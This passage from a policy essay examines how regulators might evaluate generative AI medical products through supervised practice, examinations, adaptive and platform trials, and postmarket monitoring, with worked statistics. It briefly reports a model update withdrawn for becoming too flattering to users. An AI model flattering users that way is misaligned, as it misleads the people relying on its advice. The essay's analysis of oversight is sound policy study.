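The licensing proposals rely on supervised practice as well as examinations, and Utah is already piloting autonomous prescribing. A hypothetical case shows how much supervision can prove. A state lets an AI issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so the arrangement combines supervised practice with a bounded product.

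If the physicians find no errors in 100 cases, regulators can be 95% confident, the usual statistical standard, that the error rate is below about 3%. With no errors in 500 cases, that limit falls to about 0.6%, or one in 167. The table shows the chance that a system would get through each stage without an error, for several true error rates.

| True error rate | No errors in 100 patients | No errors in 500 patients |
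|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A system that makes an error with one patient in a hundred would thus have a better than one-in-three chance of a perfect record when the physician stops approving prescriptions in advance. By the 500th patient, that system would almost certainly have been caught. A system that errs with one patient in a thousand would more likely than not still have a perfect record, and would make about 200 errors if it went on to treat 200,000 people. A regulator might reasonably accept that for acne creams, where many errors would mean irritated skin or a treatment that does not work. But 500 cases would be far too few to test a chatbot that decides who needs an ambulance.

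These figures also assume that the physicians notice every error and that later patients resemble the first 500, and neither is certain. Some acne treatments are unsuitable in pregnancy, but if the AI fails to ask whether a patient is pregnant, a physician who reads only the AI's record may not find out. Supervisors of trainee doctors have an advantage because they can examine the patient themselves. If 2% of patients were pregnant, the first 500 would include only about ten, and finding no errors in ten cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 26% in that group.

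John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), wrote in response to Utah's pilot that physicians must be able to trust that such systems "have been rigorously evaluated before they are integrated into patient care". Henry quotes his newspaper article in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. Advocates of licensing could answer Whyte that supervised cases are part of the evaluation, and that a physician's approval in advance protects those patients. This answer is weaker for people like the next 400 in the acne example, who receive their prescriptions before anyone checks them.

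### Why a pass may mean less for a model

An examination tests a candidate on a few dozen or a few hundred cases, and the licensing board infers from the results how the candidate will handle other cases. This is reasonable for doctors because examiners can already assume some basic abilities. A candidate who can manage a difficult case of heart failure will almost certainly notice that a patient has stopped breathing, and will not change the diagnosis because the patient mentioned the symptoms in a different order. Boards do not test for these abilities because nearly every candidate has them, after a lifetime in a human body and years of supervised work on wards.

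Language models lack that background, and their abilities can be uneven in ways that would be strange in a person. DHInsights notes that clinicians are in no danger of losing their jobs, three years after headlines in 2023 predicted they would soon be obsolete. Those headlines appeared when an early version of ChatGPT got a passing score on the US medical licensing examination.

Defenders of the FDA's approach can reply that the agency has recognized this problem. Its ten elements include paraphrases, reordered information, repeated runs and emotional manipulation, none of which a medical board needs to try on a human candidate. Software is also much easier to examine than a doctor, because a company can run 50,000 test conversations in a few days and repeat the whole examination after an update.

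The reply is partly right. Examiners can test for every weakness they have thought of, and the large number of cases makes up for some of what they cannot assume about a model. But doctors' shared background also covers weaknesses that nobody thought to test, and more questions of the same kinds do not replace it. Regulators should therefore give a pass less weight for a model than for a doctor, and supervised practice more, because real patients will raise matters that the examiners left out.

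Scale makes the difference more serious. If one doctor holds a mistaken belief about a drug, it puts that doctor's patients at risk, and colleagues with different training may notice. A widely used model can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. A product with the median clinician's error rate could therefore still do more harm through a single error than any one clinician could.

Doctors can also lose their licence or be sued for their mistakes, which gives them a reason to be careful in cases that no examiner will see. For software, that pressure has to fall on the company. DHInsights notes that it is unclear how a comparison with the average clinician would fit with liability rules.

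### Requirements, titles and authority

Lenz makes a more practical objection. Device makers normally begin with design inputs, written requirements for what the product must do, and derive their acceptance criteria from them. The FDA discusses how to measure performance but not how a company should write these requirements for a product that gives varying outputs and may keep changing. Lenz thinks this question should come before any discussion of risk and testing. Lenz also suspects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are new names for verification and validation, the checks device makers already carry out.

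The ten elements partly fill the gap, since a company could turn several of them into requirements. For example, a chatbot might have to recommend emergency care within two replies of a user describing symptoms that suggest a heart attack, in at least 99% of test conversations. But the FDA gives no such figures, and Covington notes that it also does not say how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require. Until it does, two companies with similar products could set very different pass marks. Companies also can't test a requirement that nobody has written, and for an open-ended product the hardest part is knowing whether the list of requirements is complete.

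The Chamber supports rigorous testing but rejects the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants the FDA to assess particular tasks, such as gathering information, identifying suitable treatments and recognising when a case needs escalation. These tasks overlap heavily with the FDA's ten elements, so the two sides could probably agree on most of the tests. They disagree about what a company could claim after its product passes. The Chamber has the stronger argument here, given the evidence that AI systems' abilities are uneven. Test results can support a label that lists the tasks tested, but users who see a certificate of competence may rely on the product for untested tasks too.

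The AMA objects to any suggestion that software could hold a doctor's position. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). In November it followed with a policy that AI should not be licensed as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*). Doctors have a professional interest in this stance. But the AMA does not oppose regulation of these products, and its response to the FDA calls for risk-based oversight. A regulator could meet the AMA's objection by examining software the way clinicians are examined, but not licensing it, which is roughly what the FDA has in mind.

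Legal authority is harder to settle. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's power over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and fear confusion between regulators. The FDA decides whether a company may sell prescribing software if the software is a device, but state authorities also have a claim if its use counts as practising medicine. Utah has already acted on its own.

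A doctor's licence covers one profession, and the FDA's version of the examination would cover one finished product with a stated use. A general conversational model isn't limited to one profession or use. Passing a medical examination would be useful evidence about its medical answers, but people also ask it about custody disputes, debts and whether to leave a partner. For some of these subjects, the developer could use another profession's examination. Others have no examining body, agreed answers or median practitioner to compare the model with.

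## Requiring controlled trials with adaptations fixed in advance

A controlled trial can produce evidence even when nobody agrees on the right answer to a question about a debt or a divorce. Researchers give one group of people access to a system, withhold it from another, and compare how the two groups fare, so they don't need to judge whether each reply was correct. If they assign people at random and the groups are large enough, the groups will be alike on average in everything except access, including characteristics that nobody measured.

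Supporters of this approach argue that only controlled trials can show whether people are better off with the system than without it. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), for example, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell over the four weeks by an average of 6.13 points for chatbot users and 2.63 points for those on the waiting list. An evaluator who followed only the users would have credited Therabot with the full 6.13-point improvement, instead of the 3.5-point difference between the groups.

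Examination results cannot fill this gap, because a model can do well on its own and still not help its users. Bean and colleagues found this in a randomised study of members of the public making medical decisions.

Conventional trials are hard to apply to chatbots because a trial follows one plan for months or years, while chatbots keep changing. A regulator would borrow the methods medicine already uses to alter a trial midway without invalidating the result.

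### Changing a trial midway

In 2025, the FDA published *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, a draft by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The draft defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on interim analysis of data from the trial's participants. Researchers must write the possible changes into the protocol before the trial starts.

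The best-known change is stopping early because the treatment clearly works. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes clots from stroke patients' brains. The investigators planned to enroll 690 patients and to check the data after a quarter, half and three-quarters of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. At the first check, after 174 patients, the odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with the procedure as without it, and the investigators stopped recruiting. By then 221 patients had joined, and the final odds ratio was 2.28.

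Researchers can also stop a trial early because it has little chance of success. An American trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke was stopped for this reason after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. About a fifth of the patients in each group had a good outcome.

Other trials begin with several arms, such as two doses and a placebo, and drop the less effective dose after an interim analysis. Researchers may also enlarge a trial if outcomes vary more than expected, or restrict recruitment to the patients who seem to benefit. A chatbot company could use the same methods to choose between two ways of handing a distressed user to a human, or to find out whether the product helps only people with mild symptoms.

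An independent committee normally reviews the interim results, which the company and investigators don't see. Investigators who knew that a treatment was doing badly might recruit different patients or try less hard to keep patients in the trial. If the rule for enlarging the trial is public, even announcing a change can reveal the interim result, because anyone can work it out from the new enrollment target.

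These methods have drawbacks. Trials tend to stop early when the data happen to be at a high point, so a simple estimate of the benefit will be too large. A trial that stops early also yields less information about safety. And if researchers enlarge a trial in response to its interim result but analyse it in the ordinary way, the chance of a false positive can more than double.

### Why five looks need stricter thresholds

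Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and researchers test for one after each fifth of the participants has finished. At each look they compute *z*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. With no real effect, *z* falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold of p < 0.05. If the five looks were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. But each look includes all the earlier data. After *k* equal batches,

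z(k) = (x(1) + x(2) + … + x(k)) / √k

where each *x* is the standardised result of one batch. The correlation between looks *j* and *k* is therefore √(j/k). For the fourth and fifth looks it is 0.89, so the fifth adds few false positives that the fourth did not already produce. Once the calculation allows for these correlations, the overall rate comes to 14.2%, almost three times the intended 5%.

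Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial that shows how this happens. Both treatments had a true success rate of 30%. When each group had 143 participants, 45 had succeeded in one and 29 in the other, giving a p-value of 0.042. A researcher using the ordinary threshold would have stopped the trial and announced a benefit. At the end of the full trial, the gap was still 16 people, but the p-value was 0.212.

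The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the overall chance of a false positive across all five is 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls as data accumulate, equal to 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k of five.

| Look | False-positive rate so far, if each look uses p < 0.05 | Pocock threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold |
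|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 4.56 (p = 0.000005) |
| 2 | 8.3% | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 3.23 (p = 0.0013) |
| 3 | 10.7% | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 2.63 (p = 0.008) |
| 4 | 12.6% | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 2.28 (p = 0.023) |
| 5 | 14.2% | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 2.04 (p = 0.041) |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop a trial early than O'Brien and Fleming's does, but a final result of p = 0.03 would fail under Pocock's rule and pass under the other. Pocock's rule also tends to need more participants. When *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* redesigned a cancer trial both ways, the Pocock version required 838 patients and the O'Brien-Fleming version 702. The O'Brien-Fleming rule seems better for a chatbot trial, because a regulator would rarely want to give up safety data for an early finding of benefit.

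Both original rules assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, which is inconvenient if a committee can meet only on certain dates. Alpha spending removes the restriction. "Alpha" is the permitted false-positive rate, and researchers choose in advance a curve showing how much of it they may have used by each point in the trial. One curve that imitates Pocock's rule is

α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

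where *t* is the fraction of the planned data collected so far. It allows 3.1% by the halfway point and the full 5% at the end. If the committee meets at 53% instead of 50%, the statisticians read the new allowance off the curve and recalculate the threshold.

Researchers can set different thresholds for stopping a trial early for benefit and for harm. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the protocol for a trial of Covid-19 treatments, does this for interim analyses at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data. The z-score thresholds are 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36 for benefit, and 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36 for harm. A regulator could ask for the same asymmetry in a chatbot trial, so that early in the trial, stopping for benefit would require much stronger evidence than stopping for harm.

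### The Bayesian alternative and the current rules

Bayesian statisticians begin with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what people knew about the treatment before the trial, and update it with the results. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance issued in January, gives the usual form of a rule for success:

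Pr(d > a) > c

Here *d* is the true effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and *c* is the required probability. Suppose a trial estimates a chatbot's benefit at 0.30 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12, and the rule requires a 97.5% probability of any benefit. With a prior that carries almost no information, the probability is 99.4% and the chatbot passes. A sceptical prior, centred on no effect and with a standard deviation of 0.10, lowers the probability to 94.5%, and the chatbot fails. Because the choice of prior can decide the outcome, the FDA wants companies to specify and justify it in advance.

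Repeated looks at the data can still increase the chance that a useless treatment succeeds. For complex adaptive trials, statisticians can simulate thousands of trials of a useless treatment and raise *c* until no more than 2.5% of them succeed, the conventional limit for a one-sided test. The FDA may also agree to a design without that calibration, especially where a company uses an informative prior based on earlier research. The makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection approved in 2022, used such a prior to combine data from an earlier trial with their main one. A chatbot company would like to do the same with a trial of last year's model, but it would first have to show that the old results are relevant to the new version.

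Neither document is final. ICH members endorsed the E20 draft for consultation in June 2025, with a note that its Bayesian section is "not fully harmonized" between regions. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies broadly welcomed the draft but objected to having to justify adaptive designs more fully than conventional ones. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not list E20 among the guidelines adopted or advancing at the June 2026 assembly. ICH scheduled its next assembly for November. Both drafts concern medicines, but the FDA's device centre already has its own guidance on Bayesian trials (2010) and adaptive trials (2016), so a chatbot company would not have to wait for either draft.

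### When the treatment itself changes

All of these methods change the study while each treatment in it stays the same. For example, a trial may drop the higher dose, but the lower dose remains the same drug throughout. A chatbot update, however, changes the treatment itself. ICH's definition also excludes design changes based entirely on information from outside the trial, which would include switching to a new model because its developer had released one.

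If a product is updated midway through a trial, the average result can hide harm from the new version. Suppose the version used in the first half improves users' symptoms by 0.5 standard deviations, and its replacement worsens them by 0.1. If equal numbers of people used each version, the trial would show an average benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, but the company would be selling the harmful version.

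A regulator who approves a version of an AI system for sale needs evidence about that version. If the maker keeps updating the product during a trial, the results support the company's record of maintenance up to the end of the trial. Those results can still be useful to a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot, which might reasonably want to know how people do with the product as its maker maintains it. Researchers often test services rather than fixed products, and a trial of psychotherapy does not fail because the therapists gained experience during it.

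Platform trials offer a way to obtain it. In a platform trial, several treatments share one control group and one set of procedures, and treatments can enter or leave while the trial continues. The British RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 and randomly assigned hospital patients with Covid-19 to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. By June it had shown that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days, from 25.7% among 4,321 controls to 22.9% among 2,104 treated patients. That month the investigators closed the hydroxychloroquine arm because the drug did not help. They later added other treatments, including aspirin, without setting up new trials.

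A regulator could treat each version of a chatbot as a new arm of a trial. Researchers would keep the version on sale in the trial when they added its successor, and they would compare each version's users with controls who enrolled during the same period. Controls who enrolled earlier may differ from new users because the public's familiarity with chatbots is changing.

A trial takes longer when it must detect a smaller difference. To have a 90% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, it needs about 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.3², or 234 people, in each group. If the platform enrols 40 people a week, recruiting for a new version and its controls takes 12 weeks. With eight weeks of follow-up and four more for checking and analysis, the trial takes about 24 weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A trial of GPT-5 that began on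 its release date would have produced results in late January 2026, after both successors were out.

Showing that an update is no worse than its predecessor is harder. If the company has to rule out a loss of 0.1 standard deviations, it needs about 2,100 people in each group, which would take two years to recruit at the same rate.

Large developers could recruit much faster, since they have millions of users and already assign some of them to new versions at random. But even with instant recruitment, the result above would still take 12 weeks of follow-up, and interim looks would save little because everyone would have enrolled before the first outcomes came in. Developers can get answers sooner by measuring a different outcome, such as whether users like the replies, but it may be the wrong one. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such comparisons had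 favoured an update it withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering.

A narrow product can avoid some of these delays if its maker keeps one version on sale for a year or more. A company that rents its model cannot always do this, because suppliers retire old versions. Limbic, which makes a therapy product for people with depression, dealt with this by including several models in its study.

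### What the therapy trials measured

Limbic runs a general language model inside software that screens what the patient says, chooses a therapeutic technique and checks each reply before the patient hears it. *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (Giese, 2026) describes the company's randomised study, which Rollwage and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers assigned 227 volunteers with concerns such as low mood or worry to a single session with a licensed human therapist, an unmodified language model, or the same model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

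On a standard scale of therapists' competence, the models averaged 4.5 inside Limbic's software and 3.2 on their own. Inside the software, they also outscored the human therapists. The four models tested (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3) differed in quality on their own but performed similarly inside the software. Giese, a partner at Innolitics, suggests that such evidence could support a predetermined change control plan that covers switching models.

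The design is promising because the researchers treated the model as something that would vary. But if the 227 people were divided evenly, only about 19 had a session with each wrapped model, too few to show that the four are interchangeable. Experts also judged how competent the sessions looked, but the study did not measure whether the volunteers felt better a month later, so in that respect it was closer to a controlled test of competence than to a treatment trial.

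The Therabot trial measured symptoms, and the benefits were large. At four and eight weeks, users with depression had improved by about 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations more than people on a waiting list. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of the difference may come from attention and hope. Staff also read the conversations. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from the chatbot. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and a regulator could not assume that it would be as effective or as safe without supervision.

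### Three tutors and three answers

Education is a better test of whether one good trial would justify approving a general system, because three randomised trials of AI tutors reported conflicting results in 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* describes eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led pupils' use of a Gemini tutor. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year, and stronger pupils benefited most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied the online learning service Khan Academy with an added AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils rarely opened the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues followed the classes of 30 instructors at an American university. Within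 the same course, sections with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than sections without it.

The trials used different products and measured different outcomes, so nobody can attribute their disagreement to a single cause. But how people used the tutors probably mattered a lot. In Sierra Leone a teacher directed the tutor's use, in Tennessee pupils could ignore it, and a university student may be able to use one to avoid thinking through the work. A regulator would have approved AI tutoring if it had seen only the first trial, but refused it if it had seen only the last.

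A larger trial in any one of these places would not have solved the problem. Suppose a tutor's true effect averages +0.1 standard deviations across all the settings where people might use it, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between settings. The tutor would then do harm in about 37% of settings. A trial with a million students in one setting would measure the effect there almost perfectly but reveal very little about the effect in others.

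An approval that rests on one trial should therefore cover only the kind of users, purpose and supervision that the trial included. Medical device makers are used to this restriction, and a company selling a therapy chatbot could accept it. A general conversational model, however, would need a separate trial for each important use, and the regulator would have to decide which uses were important. Researchers would also struggle to find a control group, since people who don't get the model under test can open a competing one on their phones. Comparing two models would show which is better, but not whether either does more good than harm.

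### Harms that a trial would miss

Critics object that trials are too small to reveal the failures people fear most. The 106 people who used Therabot in its trial were far too few to show whether a chatbot would encourage one user in 10,000 to attempt suicide. Researchers often make the problem worse by excluding the people most at risk. Limbic's researchers, for example, recruited only volunteers who reported no risk of harming themselves.

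The objection is correct, and it applies to medicines too. Drug regulators generally expect about 1,500 people to have taken a medicine intended for long-term use before they approve it, which is enough to find common side effects but not very rare ones. They approve it anyway if the benefit is clear. A sound trial, unlike a test score, measures a benefit that regulators can weigh against the remaining uncertainty about rare harm.

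Trials can also detect harms that reviewers would miss no matter how many transcripts they read. Suppose that 10% of patients relapse within a year under ordinary care, and 13% do if they use a chatbot. Of 1,000 users, 130 would relapse, and no clinician reading the conversations could pick out the 30 who would not have relapsed otherwise. Each conversation might look kind and sensible. A trial with about 1,800 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lower grades at the American university were a harm of this kind, and researchers could detect it only because some sections had no tutor.

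A regulator can protect this advantage by limiting which adaptations it accepts. It could let researchers stop a chatbot trial early for harm or futility, but require a minimum number of participants and length of follow-up before stopping for benefit. To detect failures too rare to appear even then, the regulator would need either a different kind of test before release or evidence from people already using the product.

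## Accepting more uncertainty before release and monitoring in use

Drug regulators already rely on ordinary use to reveal side effects too rare to appear in trials. For generative AI, the FDA is asking whether evidence from use could replace some of the evidence it now requires before release.

One reason to accept more uncertainty before release is that nobody can foresee how people will use an open-ended system. A company may design a chatbot to explain blood tests and then find that patients ask it whether to stop taking their medicines. Testers have to guess at such conversations until the product is released and users start supplying them in large numbers. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will probably miss it, but a product that handles 100,000 conversations a week will produce about ten examples every week.

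The consultancy Innolitics adds that a premarket study covers one version of a product and one test population, both fixed months before launch, and that the study's cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics thinks any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway, so moving the burden of evidence to after release would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence than it gets now.

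### The trade and its supporters

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA said it was considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring. Crowell lists three forms the monitoring could take. The maker could re-run the premarket benchmarks at intervals, against thresholds fixed in advance. Clinicians could periodically read a sample of real inputs and outputs. The maker could also watch for drift, such as a rise from 4% to 7% in the share of conversations that end with a referral to emergency care. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work, though Hall Render notes that the agency recognizes these agents would need evaluating too.

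Re-running benchmarks is useful when a supplier can change the foundation model without notice. But the test questions were chosen before release, so re-running them does not provide the evidence from use that justifies accepting more uncertainty before release. Innolitics' own proposal, a nightly check of the device against synthetic test data, has the same limitation. Only the clinicians' review and the drift monitoring examine what real users do.

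Clinicians who review a sample of conversations are slow to find rare failures. Suppose they read 500 of a chatbot's 100,000 weekly conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose. On average they would need 20 weeks to find the first one, and by then about 200 users would have received a dangerous recommendation. They would have a 7% chance of finding none in a year. The company could use software to pick out conversations about doses for them to read, but they would then miss any that the software failed to pick out.

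Innolitics has a commercial interest in this trade-off because it builds the automated tests that monitoring would require. But some with no product to sell also want more monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be". The American Hospital Association warned the FDA that some risks of adaptive AI may emerge only after deployment, 24x7 reports. Neither asked for less evidence before release, however.

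Device makers might accept the lighter premarket review but resist the monitoring. In an earlier consultation on AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements. It warned that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive, and it wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality rules. Those rules are a poor fit for products that drift because, as Lenz points out, it is a change in design that triggers new verification after release.

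Nobody has settled who would do the monitoring. The FDA has asked how to divide it among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Healthcare providers say developers should be responsible because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, as Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). That is reasonable for testing the software, but developers cannot see what happens to a patient after the conversation ends, so hospitals and clinicians would have to supply part of the evidence.

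The FDA has offered a similar trade before. Lenz, writing on the FDA Law Blog, recalls guidance in which the agency said it might authorise a device despite remaining questions about effectiveness if more data were collected after release, but in Lenz's experience the agency has "been reluctant to adopt this trade-off". Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

### How surveillance works now

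Device surveillance depends mainly on people reporting problems. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, while patients and individual clinicians can choose whether to report. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year and publishes them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

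The FDA can also require a company to study a device after release, either as a condition of premarket approval or by a separate order for certain devices whose failure could do serious harm. If a device proves faulty, its maker usually recalls it voluntarily, although the agency can order a recall. A software recall may only involve installing a patch.

For drugs, the FDA also has Sentinel, a system that grew out of a 2007 law and searches the insurance claims and health records of millions of patients. Analysts can compare people who took a drug with similar people who did not, and calculate how often a harm occurs. MAUDE can't provide this rate because it doesn't record how many people used a device without trouble. Sentinel works because pharmacies record every prescription they fill, but nobody makes an entry in a patient's record when the patient asks a chatbot about a rash.

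### TEMPO, a trial of the idea

The FDA is already testing a version of this trade-off in its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, announced in December 2025. According to MedTech Dive, companies in the pilot can collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. The FDA exempts them through enforcement discretion, which means the requirement still exists but the agency agrees not to enforce it against participants.

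One participant is Limbic, which uses an AI voice agent to give cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Its earlier study covered only single sessions, whereas TEMPO could show how patients fare over months of treatment.

Products in the pilot have advantages for monitoring that a general chatbot would lack. The FDA knows which companies are taking part and what each product is for. TEMPO is also linked to a Medicare programme that pays healthcare providers for measured improvements in chronic conditions, so providers have a reason to record how patients are doing. But some patients would probably improve without the product, as people on the waiting list did in the Therabot trial. Regulators should therefore ask TEMPO companies for a comparison group before treating their results as proof of effectiveness.

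### The record of reporting

Reporting systems miss most problems. In 1986, before the law required hospitals to report device problems, the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of them to the FDA. For medicines, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported.

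Manufacturers' reports of adverse events involving devices often arrive late or lack valid dates, and both problems make it harder to spot a pattern quickly. Everhart and colleagues (2025) found in the *BMJ* that nearly 30% of reports had one of these problems. About half of those were confirmed as late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates.

The forms work better for reporting broken machinery than software errors. Federal rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If a program that reads scans has a stated sensitivity of 90% and misses a tumour, its maker can say it performed as specified. A single report also can't show that a program has become worse at reading scans from older patients, because that requires knowing how many such scans it has read correctly.

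Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, examined 429 reports about devices with AI components. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events, about a quarter, and lacked the information to judge another 148. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports about such devices from 2010 to 2023, and fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of them. The hundreds of other products very likely had problems that were not reported, probably because people did not notice them or did not blame the software.

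The FDA's outside advisers discussed better monitoring methods in 2024. According to RAPS, they suggested that companies regularly review chat transcripts, that users report errors to the manufacturer, and that the reports go into a central database. Reviewing transcripts would help most, because it does not depend on a user realising that the advice was wrong.

Recalls give a more worrying picture than the reports. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study linked the recalls to missing clinical validation, meaning that makers had not reported testing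 the devices on patients or their data. This does not prove that validation would have prevented the faults, since devices with and without it may differ in other ways. But testing before release has the best chance of finding faults that appear within a year, which is a reason not to cut it too far.

### When the promised evidence comes late

Since 1992, the FDA has accepted more uncertainty before release for some drugs through accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition after showing an effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, that measure might be tumour size. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

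Some patients have received valuable drugs years earlier as a result. But in 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those were past their original completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion over four years on drugs with overdue trials. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) found that confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 of 46 accelerated cancer drug approvals that were more than five years old.

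A drug can stay on sale for years after a trial fails to show a benefit. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and Makena remained on the market until 2023.

Once a company is selling its product, it has little reason to hurry a study that might end the sales. Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and by simplifying the process for withdrawing that approval.

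Supporters of the trade for AI can fairly reply that monitoring a chatbot is easier than running a cancer trial, because the company's servers record every conversation and it doesn't need to recruit anyone. Those records don't show whether the user recovered, however, and a company may still be slow to look for problems or report them. A regulator could protect itself by giving the authorisation an expiry date. The company would have to begin monitoring by the day of release, deliver results by fixed dates, and withdraw the product if harms passed an agreed threshold. If the results did not arrive, the authorisation would lapse without the years of argument that kept Makena on sale.

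### Which harms monitoring can catch

Even well-run monitoring can replace pre-release evidence only for some harms. Someone has to be able to notice the harm before many more people suffer it, and trace it to the product. The company must then be able to reverse the harm, or at least stop it from continuing.

A harm is easiest to trace to its cause when it is otherwise rare. Doctors connected thalidomide with missing and shortened limbs in newborns because they hardly ever saw such defects. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) increased the risk of heart attacks, which are common, and stayed on sale from 1999 until 2004, when a randomised trial confirmed the danger and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

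A general chatbot can cause harms of very different kinds, and they do not all meet these conditions:

| | Wrong drug dose | Slow emotional dependence | Single catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone see it? | Usually, if the patient falls ill | Often not, even the user | Yes, once it has happened |
| Can someone trace it to the chatbot? | If someone asks and the transcript survives | Rarely, without a comparison group | Perhaps, from account records |
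| Will someone notice in time? | Often within days | Perhaps after months or years | No |
| Can the developer reverse it? | For later users | In part | No |

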